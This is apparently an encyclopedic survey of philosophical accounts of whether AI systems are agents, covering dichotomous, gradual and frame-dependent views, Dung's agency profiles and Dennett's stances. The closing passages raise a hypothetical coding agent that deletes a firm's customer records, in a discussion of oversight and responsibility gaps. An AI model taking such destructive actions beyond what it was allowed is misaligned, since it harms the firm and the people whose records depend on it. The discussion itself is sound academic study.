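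They also distinguish actions from operations. An operation leads to a result that someone else has defined, while an action has a purpose for whoever performs it. Translating a letter is an action for a person but an operation for a machine, and they use the word "task" for both. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and an "interlocutor automaton", meaning a machine that can hold up its side of a conversation and gives people access to what others have written. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because it was trained on such writing. The user supplies the rest by treating the machine as a partner, much as people hold imaginary conversations with absent friends.

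Facal reports that Barandiaran, in Montreal, described current AI as intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had called the same systems "agency without intelligence". Floridi requires only that an agent can do things without outside control, so the two disagree mainly about what agency is.

### Whether AI systems already meet the conditions

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems already satisfy all three conditions. An observer can tell such a system apart from its surroundings, and its programming requires it to make the same distinction. It uses computing resources to change its environment. It has a goal, such as minimising errors or maximising a reward. Longin concludes that the conditions are too easy to meet and proposes a scale with stricter forms of agency above them.

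However, Longin states the conditions more strictly than he applies them. In his summary, a system's norms come from the system itself, but when he turns to AI, he counts any goal supplied by a programmer as the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly reject this, writing that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. They also remark that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together and it does something its designer finds useful, neither of which meets their conditions. Longin acknowledges that they are sceptical about artificial agents. He may have shown that machines are agents in some weaker sense, but not by the definition he cites.

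Systems that learn provide a better argument for machine agency. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social rules, begin outside an individual, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward, so failure does change it. Clémence Bergerot, who studies such programs, argued in Montreal that they have rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-directedness. She considered these limited because designers specify the goals and the boundary between program and environment, and she preferred to describe them as varying degrees of agency-like capacities. Someone who insists on self-maintenance can answer that a program keeps running just as well whether its reward is low or high, and that if its developers delete it, it has failed by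 their standard.

### Fixed objectives and octopus tentacles

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also compare AI systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that current AI systems pursue objectives that people fixed in advance, and that models like ChatGPT cannot learn from events as they happen. They conclude that these systems only appear to have goals and lack even basic agency. Unlike Searle, they do not think basic agency requires consciousness, since bacteria have such agency, and they leave open whether a future machine could have it without being conscious.

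Sebo points out that people's ends also come partly from outside them. The same is true of the bacterium, since evolution gave it the goal of survival. The relevant difference is that the bacterium will die if it does badly, so the argument needs to require self-maintenance. The claim about learning is also too strong for AI agents. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but a coding agent can use test results and its own notes to change its approach during a task.

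In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus to criticise an influential definition of an agent that Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. On their definition, a system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can operate without outside control and learns from experience. A self-driving car's software seems to qualify when it finds a way round an obstacle. Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacle qualifies too. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends.

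Figà-Talamanca thinks the tentacle is still not an agent. Its movement counts as fetching because it brings food to the octopus's mouth. The same movement by a severed tentacle might be only a twitch. The tentacle lacks what he calls functional unity, which requires a system both to generate its own goals and to pursue them. The whole octopus has this unity, but AI systems do not. For example, a car's software counts as driving somewhere only because a passenger wants to go there.

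One objection is that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can still recognise a sailor's steering or calculating as an action on its own, whereas we cannot do this with a compass or an AI system. This reply is weak for the coding agent, because someone who saw it run a failing test, edit the code and run the test again could tell what it was working towards without knowing who had given it the job. The comparison with the tentacle therefore has to depend on where the goals come from. Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees could also accept that the tentacle has a little agency. Carls-Diamante has suggested that the tentacle might have its own consciousness, though other researchers dispute this.

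Figà-Talamanca also considers a self-driving car whose software changes the route to refuel. He argues that the software preserves the car, and its own functioning only indirectly, even though it seems to be looking after itself. Even if the car and the software are counted as one system, that system is not much like a bacterium, because a car with an empty tank can sit in a garage for months and drive away once refuelled, while a starved bacterium breaks down.

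He proposes that AI systems are scaffolds, parts of the environment that people use to think and act. Unlike a ladder or a notebook, they change their behaviour in response to events, and it can be hard to say whose action the result is.

### Degrees among living things

Barandiaran and colleagues do not think all agents are equal. A bacterium registers changes in chemical concentration but has no access to its own position in space. Honeybees may find their way home by matching what they see to a remembered sequence of views. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances, and people can think about space with abstract symbols. Barandiaran and colleagues describe these differences as partly quantitative and partly qualitative, and they allow that norms can be stronger or weaker.

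If the argument about language models is right, the coding agent has no individuality or normativity, however well it plans. Barandiaran accordingly treats agency as a real difference between types of system. One can therefore consistently hold that agency comes in degrees from bacteria to people and that no current machine has any. Evidence that animal capacities differ by degree does not count against this position, because it does not show that machines are anywhere on the same scale.

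The position does not fully match either the mild or the strong form of the dichotomic conception. As in the strong form, more memory, better planning and further training would not make a machine an agent. But engineers might create an agent by building a machine whose own activity kept it in existence. The difference may also rest on an underlying continuum, like the difference between ice and water, since Barandiaran describes a series of steps from tornadoes through protocells to bacteria.

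The line's exact position is uncertain. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the scientist modelling a system often decides what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction rather than merely taking part in it. This is awkward, because they wanted a definition of agency that did not depend on an observer's choices.

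## Accounts on which agency comes in degrees

Neither the thermostat nor the coding agent acts under Davidson's standard, but both do under the definition in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook. The textbook, quoted in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024), defines an agent as something that acts in an environment and gives worms, thermostats, aeroplanes and countries as examples. Neither standard distinguishes between the two machines, although the thermostat can only switch a heater on and off, while the coding agent can trace a fault through thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

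Longin thinks existing definitions of agency are either too narrow or too broad. Narrow ones like Davidson's exclude every artificial system, while the broad one from Barandiaran and colleagues, as Longin applies it, includes nearly all of them. He adds that the narrow definitions also fit people poorly, because most of what people do in a day is automatic. He proposes a gradual conception that can place systems between these extremes.

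This motive does not prove that agency comes in degrees, because two systems can differ greatly without either being an agent. To make their case, proponents of a gradual conception must explain what comes in degrees and why it counts as agency.

### Ordered levels

Longin proposes a scale with separate steps. The broad definition sets the conditions for the lowest step, Davidson's sets those for the highest, and systems that meet intermediate conditions fall between them. One candidate for a middle step is a minimal theory of mind, a basic ability to track what others are doing and have encountered. Another is animal agency, which requires a body, some form of subjectivity, elementary mental states and the ability to start moving on one's own.

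Longin develops only the first candidate, and in 2020 he thought that few if any existing systems met it. A chess program does not need to track what its opponent has seen, so it would stay on the lowest step. The thermostat would be there too, if the broad conditions are applied as Longin applies them. His scale could include finer distinctions, but so far it has few.

Sociologists have developed scales for a different purpose. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), contrast classical sociology, which holds that only humans can act, with the looser way people talk about software agents and robots that do things for them. They ask whether it makes sense to restrict the word "action" to the intended behaviour of conscious humans. Rammert (2008), in *Where the Action Is*, argues that people, machines and programs now often produce results together,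 and that a gradual concept of agency describes such mixtures better.

His scale for devices has five levels. A hammer is passive, because it moves only when someone moves it. A record player is semi-active, because one part of what it does runs by itself. An adaptive heating system is reactive, because it has a feedback loop, and a car's stabilisation system is proactive, because its program activates itself. Cooperative systems consist of several parts that coordinate with one another. On this scale the thermostat is reactive, while the coding agent is at least proactive and may be cooperative when several copies divide up a job. The scale separates the two machines by how much they do without a person, and does not assess whether either has beliefs or reasons.

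Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels of agency at the Montreal symposium in May 2026, as Facal reports. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these states and revise them. Sebo thinks that minimal agency is enough for describing many living things, while moral status and responsibility have more to do with the other two levels. He advises people to ask which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

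Much of Sebo's scheme is compatible with the views it is supposed to replace. Davidson's conditions for agency resemble Sebo's conditions for intentional agency, and Korsgaard's resemble those for rational agency. Davidson could accept the whole scheme except for calling the lowest level "agency". In Adler's terms, the levels even differ in kind, since a system with beliefs has something that a system without them lacks.

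Ordered levels have a more serious problem when applied to machines. Each of Sebo's levels includes the capacities of the one below. This is plausible for animals, because creatures that reflect on their desires also have desires and look after themselves, but engineers need not give machines the lower capacities before the higher ones. The coding agent, for example, does not fit well at any single level. It can output a criticism of its own reasoning, which resembles rational agency, but it is weak on the autonomy that belongs to the minimal level, because it does nothing until someone gives it a task.

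### Intelligence and autonomy

One way to avoid the difficulty is to measure capacities separately. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) uses two dimensions, intelligence and autonomy. She uses "autonomy" in the technical sense of operating without outside intervention, not in Kant's sense of setting one's own ends. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy because it can clean a house without constant supervision.

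Misselhorn counts a chess program as an agent because it selects moves that suit its objective of winning. She answers the objection that the programmers really make the decisions by noting that they could not choose the program's move in a particular position, and that it plays far better than they do. She concedes that the software still determines every move, so her reply concerns only what people can predict and control. But she thinks people would still be agents if the laws of nature determined everything they do, and no one could predict their behaviour in that case either.

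If unpredictability were enough for agency, a die would be an agent, since nobody can predict how it will fall. Misselhorn's argument works better when it also includes her other condition, that the program's behaviour suits its objective, because a die has no objective. The combined argument is a reply to the claim that the programmers choose the moves, but not to Davidson's complaint that the program has no idea what winning is.

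Even if agency has only two dimensions, it may be impossible to rank two systems. A robot vacuum cleaner may run all day without anyone's help but does little calculation, while a chess program calculates a great deal but stops after each move until its opponent replies. If the vacuum cleaner scores higher on autonomy and the chess program scores higher on intelligence, neither has more agency overall.

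### Dung's five dimensions

The most detailed of these accounts comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, who describes agency profiles with five dimensions.

The most basic dimension of agency is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them despite disturbances. Following Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator does not because it doesn't keep seeking out any state.

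A higher level requires what psychologists call goal-directed control. The system represents how good each outcome would be and how likely each action is to produce it, then selects the action with the highest expected value.

*EV*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, *V*(*o*) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Under habitual control, by contrast, the system stores a value for the action itself, learned from past rewards, and does not represent the outcome.

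The two forms of control can produce the same behaviour, but an experiment can tell them apart. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unpleasant to the rat while it is away from the lever, then lets the rat press the lever again but delivers no food. If the rat presses less than before, its behaviour depended on the value of the food. If it presses just as much, it was acting from habit. Dung cites such devaluation experiments as evidence that researchers can study goal-directed control in animals.

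Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intentional intervention. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start its own behaviour. Animals can do this, and so can a program that keeps playing a video game without prompting, but ChatGPT, as Dung described it, waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and it can develop new goals. Dung gives cats as an example.

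Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a person, who then acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls something under human supervision, or if its environment is only virtual, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world by itself. Dung accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move nothing but their eyes, have diminished agency on this dimension, although they score high on the other four.

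Planning is the ability to pursue a goal by making decisions that depend on one another over time, or by predicting far ahead. Its minimal form is a learned sensitivity to how useful intermediate steps are. Reinforcement learning can produce this sensitivity because it trains systems to maximise total reward instead of immediate reward. If a detour earns 0 points now and 10 later, while the direct route earns 3 and then nothing, a well-trained system takes the detour. Dung excludes sensitivity that is wholly built in, because it is inflexible.

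The last dimension is acting for reasons, which Dung calls "intentionality", though not in Searle's sense of being about something. Dung holds that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them. Beliefs here are information that the system can combine with different motives and correct in response to evidence. Dung leaves open whether a simpler system could act for reasons in some other way.

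Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock things over, but its autonomy and efficacy would serve no purpose. Apart from this requirement, the dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system can score high on one and low on another. None of them is defined in terms of consciousness. Dung regards this as an advantage, because consciousness is hard to study and any dispute about it would otherwise become a dispute about agency.

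However, Dung assumes that artificial systems could be agents and does not try to refute Searle. His reason is that an account that excluded them from the start could not describe how they differ. This is a reason to find the profiles useful, but not a reason for someone who thinks agency requires a biological mind to change their view. Dung recognises this distinction and says the account can serve either as a theory of what agency is or as a practical tool for comparing systems.

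### A worked example

The scores below profile the adult, the rat and the coding agent on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high). They are illustrative judgments based on Dung's descriptions.

| Dimension | Adult | Rat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Planning | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Acting for reasons | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The rat and the coding agent both find another way when the usual one fails, so they score the same on goal-directedness. The rat starts its own activity and learns new preferences. The coding agent chooses many of its steps, but only after someone gives it a job, and it works on files under a programmer's supervision. It can carry out a longer sequence of connected steps than we would expect from a rat. The scores for acting for reasons are the most doubtful. The rat may combine what it knows about the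 maze with hunger on one day and thirst on another, and the coding agent revises its diagnosis after a failed test, but many philosophers would give both a zero for acting for reasons.

The adult scores higher than the coding agent on every dimension, so the adult has more agency no matter how we weight the dimensions. The adult also has more agency than the rat. They score the same on autonomy and efficacy, but Dung's rule only requires one system to score at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one.

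The rat and the coding agent can't be ranked this way, because the rat is ahead on autonomy and efficacy while the coding agent is ahead on planning. We can say which is more of an agent only on a particular dimension. But if the coding agent deserved only a 1 for planning, the rat would score at least as high on every dimension and would rank higher overall.

The rat's scores add up to 10 and the coding agent's to 7, but these totals don't settle which has more agency. Comparing them assumes that the dimensions are equally important. If planning counted four times as much as each of the others, both would have 13 points, and with any greater weight the coding agent would be ahead. The numbers also show only the order of the levels, so planning could just as well be scored 0, 1, 10 and 20 as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Even with equal weights, the coding agent would then have 15 points and the rat would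 still have 10.

The more dimensions agency has, the less often one system can be ranked above another. If two systems' scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one would be ahead on all *n* dimensions would be 2<sup>1−*n*</sup>, which is a half for two dimensions and one sixteenth for five. Rankings are probably more common than that, because real scores are not independent, and an animal that is good at one thing is often good at others. A machine's abilities are less closely tied to one another, so pairs that include a machine should be harder to rank.

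By Dung's definition, the thermostat has high efficacy because it changes the temperature of a real room without anyone's help. If it counts as goal-directed at all, it has more efficacy than the coding agent, and the two cannot be ranked either. Dung's account still distinguishes them, since their profiles are plainly different, but it does not confirm that the coding agent is more of an agent than the thermostat.

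A different definition of efficacy would restore the ranking. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. A system scores 3 if it has limited effects on the physical world, or if it has substantial effects that a person has to carry out. The thermostat would meet the first condition, and a coding agent whose changes take effect only after a programmer approves them would roughly meet the second. Both would then score 3 on efficacy, and the coding agent would score at least as high as the thermostat on the other four dimensions.

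Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also choose different dimensions. They keep autonomy and efficacy but replace the rest with the complexity of the system's goals and its generality across tasks. They leave out whether a system acts for reasons because they are interested in how much oversight it needs, and a robot can cross a room successfully without having beliefs like a person's. They point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so a profile describes a model together with the program around it. This makes profiles useful to a regulator, but the choice of dimensions depends partly on what someone wants to know.

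### Studying aspects of agency separately

Symons and Abumusab recommend studying different aspects of agency in the settings where they occur, without a fixed list of dimensions and without first deciding which systems pass a threshold. They reject thresholds partly because the usual ones work poorly for infants, chimpanzees and some people with cognitive disabilities. A young child, for example, may grab a toy intentionally without understanding the consequences.

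Their other reason is practical. Suppose a car crashes while its automatic driving system is on. To work out how far the driver or the developers are to blame, investigators have to distinguish what the software decided from what the driver decided. Symons and Abumusab think that starting by denying that the car is any sort of agent makes this harder. They add that the car's agency varies with its surroundings, so it may be high on a quiet motorway and lower in a crowded city. Its social agency may be very low, because making way for an ambulance depends on what local people expect. Pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to mount the pavement, which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco.

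Symons and Abumusab also discuss anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver consciously could. They conclude that the system has a capacity beyond unaided human agency, and that the driver is not morally responsible for each adjustment. But an engineer could say all of this without using the word "agency". The brakes control the wheels more quickly and accurately than the driver can. The example supports the undisputed view that control comes in degrees, but not the further claim that agency does.

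### Whether these accounts include too much

Someone who holds the dichotomic conception, such as a Davidsonian, can object that all these accounts measure complexity, control or independence from people. Those are worth measuring, but a system could have a great deal of them and still do nothing for a reason. Dung, for example, counts bacteria and chess programs as minimally goal-directed, and he says that the behaviour of a sufficiently complex language model is easiest to predict by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Rammert's scale gives even a hammer a level.

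Dung replies that he follows established usage. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers all connect agency with the pursuit of goals, and each of his other dimensions also appears in existing accounts. This shows that he has not changed the subject. The reply is less effective against someone who thinks that AI researchers use the word loosely, since their usage is part of the dispute.

Dung can also point out that his account excludes some things, such as tables, calculators and the robot that moves at random. They fail its requirement of minimal goal-directedness, which depends on whether it is useful to attribute goals to a system. He maintains that a useful attribution picks out a real pattern in the system's behaviour, which would exist even if nobody noticed it. If he is wrong, the lowest level of agency depends on the people describing the system, and a critic could fairly say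 that it is not really a level of agency.

A further reply is that little follows from a low score. Misselhorn calls chess programs agents but holds that no AI system is morally responsible for what it does. Dung says that minimal goal-directedness is not enough for moral status. Calling a bacterium a minimal agent therefore implies much less than it seems to. The dichotomist may accept this and ask why anyone then needs the word "agent". The best answer is that the same dimensions describe both a bacterium and an adult human, so researchers can compare them in the same terms. A Davidsonian could also use Dung's profiles while regarding only the last dimension as agency proper.

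### The adult human at the top of the scale

Other critics object that the gradual accounts are still too close to the traditional one. Longin puts Davidson's conditions at the top of his scale, and Sebo associates his highest level with adult humans, so a rat or a machine appears as an incomplete person. Facal reports that participants at the Montreal symposium asked whether accounts centred on reflection and autonomy describe agency in general or one culture's idea of a person. Several wanted to examine other forms of agency on their own terms.

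The objection is strongest against ordered levels, because they must have a highest level. A profile does not have to give people the highest score on every dimension. Chess programs plan better than people within the game, and Dung's treatment of locked-in syndrome implies that some adult humans score lower than a rat on efficacy. Dung also warns against assuming that an animal's or machine's beliefs must correspond exactly to human ones.

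But people chose these dimensions, and they started from what matters in human action. Dung's list includes acting for reasons because philosophers have long regarded it as central to human agency, but it leaves out the ability to stay on course across an ocean, which many birds have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly avoid the human standard, since the top of their efficacy scale is nearly complete control of the physical environment, which no person has. But a dictator would score higher than a prisoner on that scale, and this seems more like a difference in power than in agency. Without any human standard, it is hard to say why a dimension measures agency and not some other capacity.

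For this reason, a moderate dependence on the human case may be unavoidable. People learn the word "agent" from human examples and extend it to other cases by resemblance. That does not make other agents defective, just as learning the word "arm" from human bodies does not make an octopus defective. It would be a mistake to treat a low score on reflection as a low score overall, and Dung avoids this by refusing to combine the dimensions.

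### Whether one lower threshold would be enough

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree with Symons and Abumusab that the usual threshold for agency is too high, because it excludes most animals. They would lower the threshold instead of giving it up. They see a "categorical difference" between a system with some agent-like qualities and one that has agency.

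On this account, a system is an agent if things can be up to it. Whether a cat scratches the sofa can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair is not. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire of ways to act, and its environment. Its actions change all of these in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking all sorts of objects.

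Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this test to two systems from 2023. In a simulated village called Smallville, a language model controlled each character, and a program stored what the character did and retrieved relevant memories before its next move. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, some changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model, but only inside the simulation. The other system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and run them on real laboratory equipment. They say it does not qualify because it had a fixed set of four tools and kept no history between experiments. They conclude that no language model was yet an agent, but that a system combining the memory of the Smallville characters with adaptable tools might be one.

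A coding agent that keeps notes between jobs and writes new tools for itself comes close to this description. It is harder to say whether it forms new goals. If it decides to write some missing tests before fixing a bug, writing the tests may be a new goal or just a step towards fixing the bug. The same doubt applies to the monkey, whose interest in cracking things open began as a way of getting food.

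The main argument for the threshold is practical. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that people trust agents but only rely on machines, so they need to know which they are dealing with. Their example of a cat does not fit this distinction well, because someone whose cat pushes mugs off tables stops leaving mugs there, as they would with a clumsy robot. The kind of trust van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have in mind requires the trusted party to understand why something is wrong and to care about other people's well-being, and they say that people extend it only to rational and moral agents. An argument from this kind of trust would therefore support a much higher threshold than the one they propose.

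A low threshold for agency is compatible with degrees above it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that much more is up to a person than to a bee, and Dung also sets a threshold, minimal goal-directedness. Dung counts bacteria as minimal agents, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because their responses depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned as individuals. A profile can record both that a bacterium pursues goals and that it lacks the required kind of individual history. A further argument would be needed to show that only one of these features marks the beginning of agency.

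Some decisions require a yes or a no, such as whether to let a coding agent change a firm's records without supervision. The firm would do better to base that decision on how often the system makes serious mistakes and whether anyone can undo them than on whether it passes van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test, since a system could pass and still be too unreliable for the job, and a simple program that fails might be safe.

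## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Dung decides whether a system has goals by asking whether attributing goals to it is useful. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller partly decides whether a system changes the conditions of its interactions. Yet both accounts present agency as a property of the system itself. Other philosophers and computer scientists think that whether a system is an agent also depends on how someone describes it, for example on where they draw its boundary and which of its changes they count.

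### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. On the physical stance, people use the laws of nature, for example to work out where a sliding rock will stop. On the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as its maker intended. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of a clockwork clock. Someone could calculate from its parts that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes, but it is easier to assume that it works as a clock should. On the intentional stance, people treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. In Philosophy Now, Dennett applies this stance to people, animals, chess computers and even a thermostat, which "wants" to maintain a certain temperature. Strasser and Wilby propose a further "AI-stance" for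 social dealings with machines.

Successfully predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it does not obviously show that the beliefs are real. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think it is an objective matter of what is inside a person, like having a virus. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging.

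In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position between the two by asking what makes any pattern real. He used pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a short rule and a list of exceptions can replace the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule takes 100 bits and each of *k* exceptions takes 10, which is enough to pick out one dot among 900.

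Length of description = 100 + 10*k*

With 20 exceptions, the description takes 300 bits and saves 600. With 80 exceptions it saves nothing, though a more efficient code might still save some.

The same idea applies to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is on or off, and a single rule determines its next state. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer out of them. To predict the computer's next move from the physical stance, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. From the intentional stance, the observer only has to work out the best move. This is riskier, because the program may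 play badly, but it takes far less calculation.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires pick out real patterns in human behaviour for the same reason. We can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but we have no hope of predicting it by tracing the signals through his nerves. By contrast, the patterns astrologers claim to see don't help anyone predict events.

Two real patterns can nevertheless conflict. Two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same woman, predict her behaviour about equally well for many years, and still disagree about what she will do on an important occasion. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs are hers. He still thinks an interpretation is wrong if the observer has to keep inventing bizarre beliefs to explain away failed predictions.

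The intentional stance looks too generous when it attributes beliefs and desires to a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes using words like "belief" and "want" only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. Whenever a thermostat turns the heating on, a sensor has cooled past a set point and closed a switch, so mentioning what the thermostat wants adds nothing. A coding agent may search a file on one occasion, rewrite a function on another and install a missing package on a third. These steps have little in common except that each helps to make a test pass. The paper's condition would therefore justify attributing goals to the coding agent but not to the thermostat.

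### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, give a more exact way to state how one is describing a system. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values and a stated meaning, and a level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone ordering wine needs a level that includes price and supplier, while a taster needs one that includes sweetness and acidity.

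In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders apply this method to the definition of an agent that Figà-Talamanca criticised. The definition has three conditions, and a system meets or fails each of them at a given level. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A rock is not interactive for someone who watches it from ten metres away for ten seconds. But it erodes over a very long period, so it is interactive at a level that includes such periods.

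A learning machine called Menace shows how the verdict on agency can change with the description. Donald Michie, who wrote about it in 1961, built it from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. On Menace's turn, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a tie, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. Over many games, Menace learns to avoid losing.

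Suppose the first box holds four beads for each of three opening moves, one of which is the centre. The chance that Menace opens in the centre is 4/12, or about 33 per cent. If it does so and wins, the box will hold seven centre beads out of 15, raising the chance to about 47 per cent.

The first level includes the moves and results of many games but not the contents of the boxes. At this level, Menace is an agent. It is interactive because it responds to its opponent's moves, autonomous because it opens each game without waiting for the opponent, and adaptable because the rule that seemed to govern its opening has changed.

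If the observables also include *n*<sub>*m*</sub>(*s*), the number of beads for move *m* in position *s*, one rule gives the probability of every move in every game.

*P*(*m* | *s*, *n*) = *n*<sub>*m*</sub>(*s*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *n*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*)

Winning changes the state of Menace's matchboxes but not its rules, which include the procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level of description, Menace is therefore not adaptable and not an agent, although the matchboxes are the same whichever level is used.

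Floridi and Sanders reach the same result for learning software in general, which seems adaptable until the description includes its code. Similarly, a programmer who sees only the coding agent's behaviour will notice that it changes its approach after a failed test, while an engineer who also looks at the model and its input will see the same fixed function applied to a longer text.

Floridi and Sanders can answer the objection that their view absurdly lets a company turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing its code. They can say that the system is an agent at one level of description and not at a more detailed one, both before and after publication. Publication only gives more people access to the detailed level.

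A person might not count as adaptable either, if described in enough detail. If a scientist could include the state of every cell in a woman's brain among the observables, her learning might turn out to be a change of state under unchanging physical laws. A detailed description of Menace or the coding agent therefore cannot show that it is not really an agent, unless a similar description would show the same about her.

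The three conditions are also easy to meet. Floridi and Sanders observe that a pendulum seems autonomous to someone who leaves out gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptive when the description includes air resistance, and interactive when it also includes the whistling sound the pendulum makes. At that level the pendulum appears to satisfy all three conditions, though hardly anyone would call it an agent. Stating the level of description makes the verdict clear without showing that the level is a sensible one.

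### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, mostly reinforcement learning researchers at Google DeepMind, argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that agency depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that the system itself does not supply. They adapt the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties and argue that each depends on such a frame.

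| Property | What the frame has to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary between the system and its environment | A stick that someone is using may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | The variables in the causal model | One choice of variables may reveal an agent where another reveals none |
| Normativity | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees may seem to have that temperature as its goal |
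| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule stays the same |

Their argument about normativity uses a result from research on inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. Suppose the reward is zero for every action in every state.

If *R*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for all *s* and *a*, then Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0 for every way of behaving.

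Every behaviour then earns the maximum possible total, so any behaviour is consistent with this reward. Researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to exclude such empty goals. Abel and colleagues remark that without such a principle, a rock could have the goal of convincing every observer that it is a rock.

The four arguments differ in strength. Someone who moves the boundary may only be asking about a different system. A person with a stick and a person without one are different systems, and whether each is an agent could still be a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality may be special in this way, but their case does not depend on it alone. The choice of causal variables is also partly constrained, since investigators who left the driving software out of their model of a car crash would have made a mistake.

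Barandiaran and colleagues have a good reply about normativity. The result about rewards concerns what observers can infer from behaviour, but a bacterium's standard of success comes from the chemistry that keeps it alive, which biologists can study directly. Abel and colleagues could answer that someone still has to decide that staying alive is the kind of standard that matters. That would make the definition of agency a matter of choice, but the bacterium would need sugar under any definition. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

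### Agency as an ascription

Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, ties agency to responsibility. On his view, agency is ascriptive, which means that calling something an agent is a practical judgment about whether it is responsible for what it does. He denies that agency is a hidden property "out there" for people to discover, and argues that they should instead ask what reasons they have for wanting to regard a machine as an agent.

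Suppose again that a coding agent deletes a firm's customer records. Tollon's approach focuses on the people and institutions around the agent, such as whoever installed it and whoever was supposed to check its work. He connects the problem to research on responsibility gaps, cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems fully to blame. He also wants discussions of agency to address how these systems should fit into people's lives.

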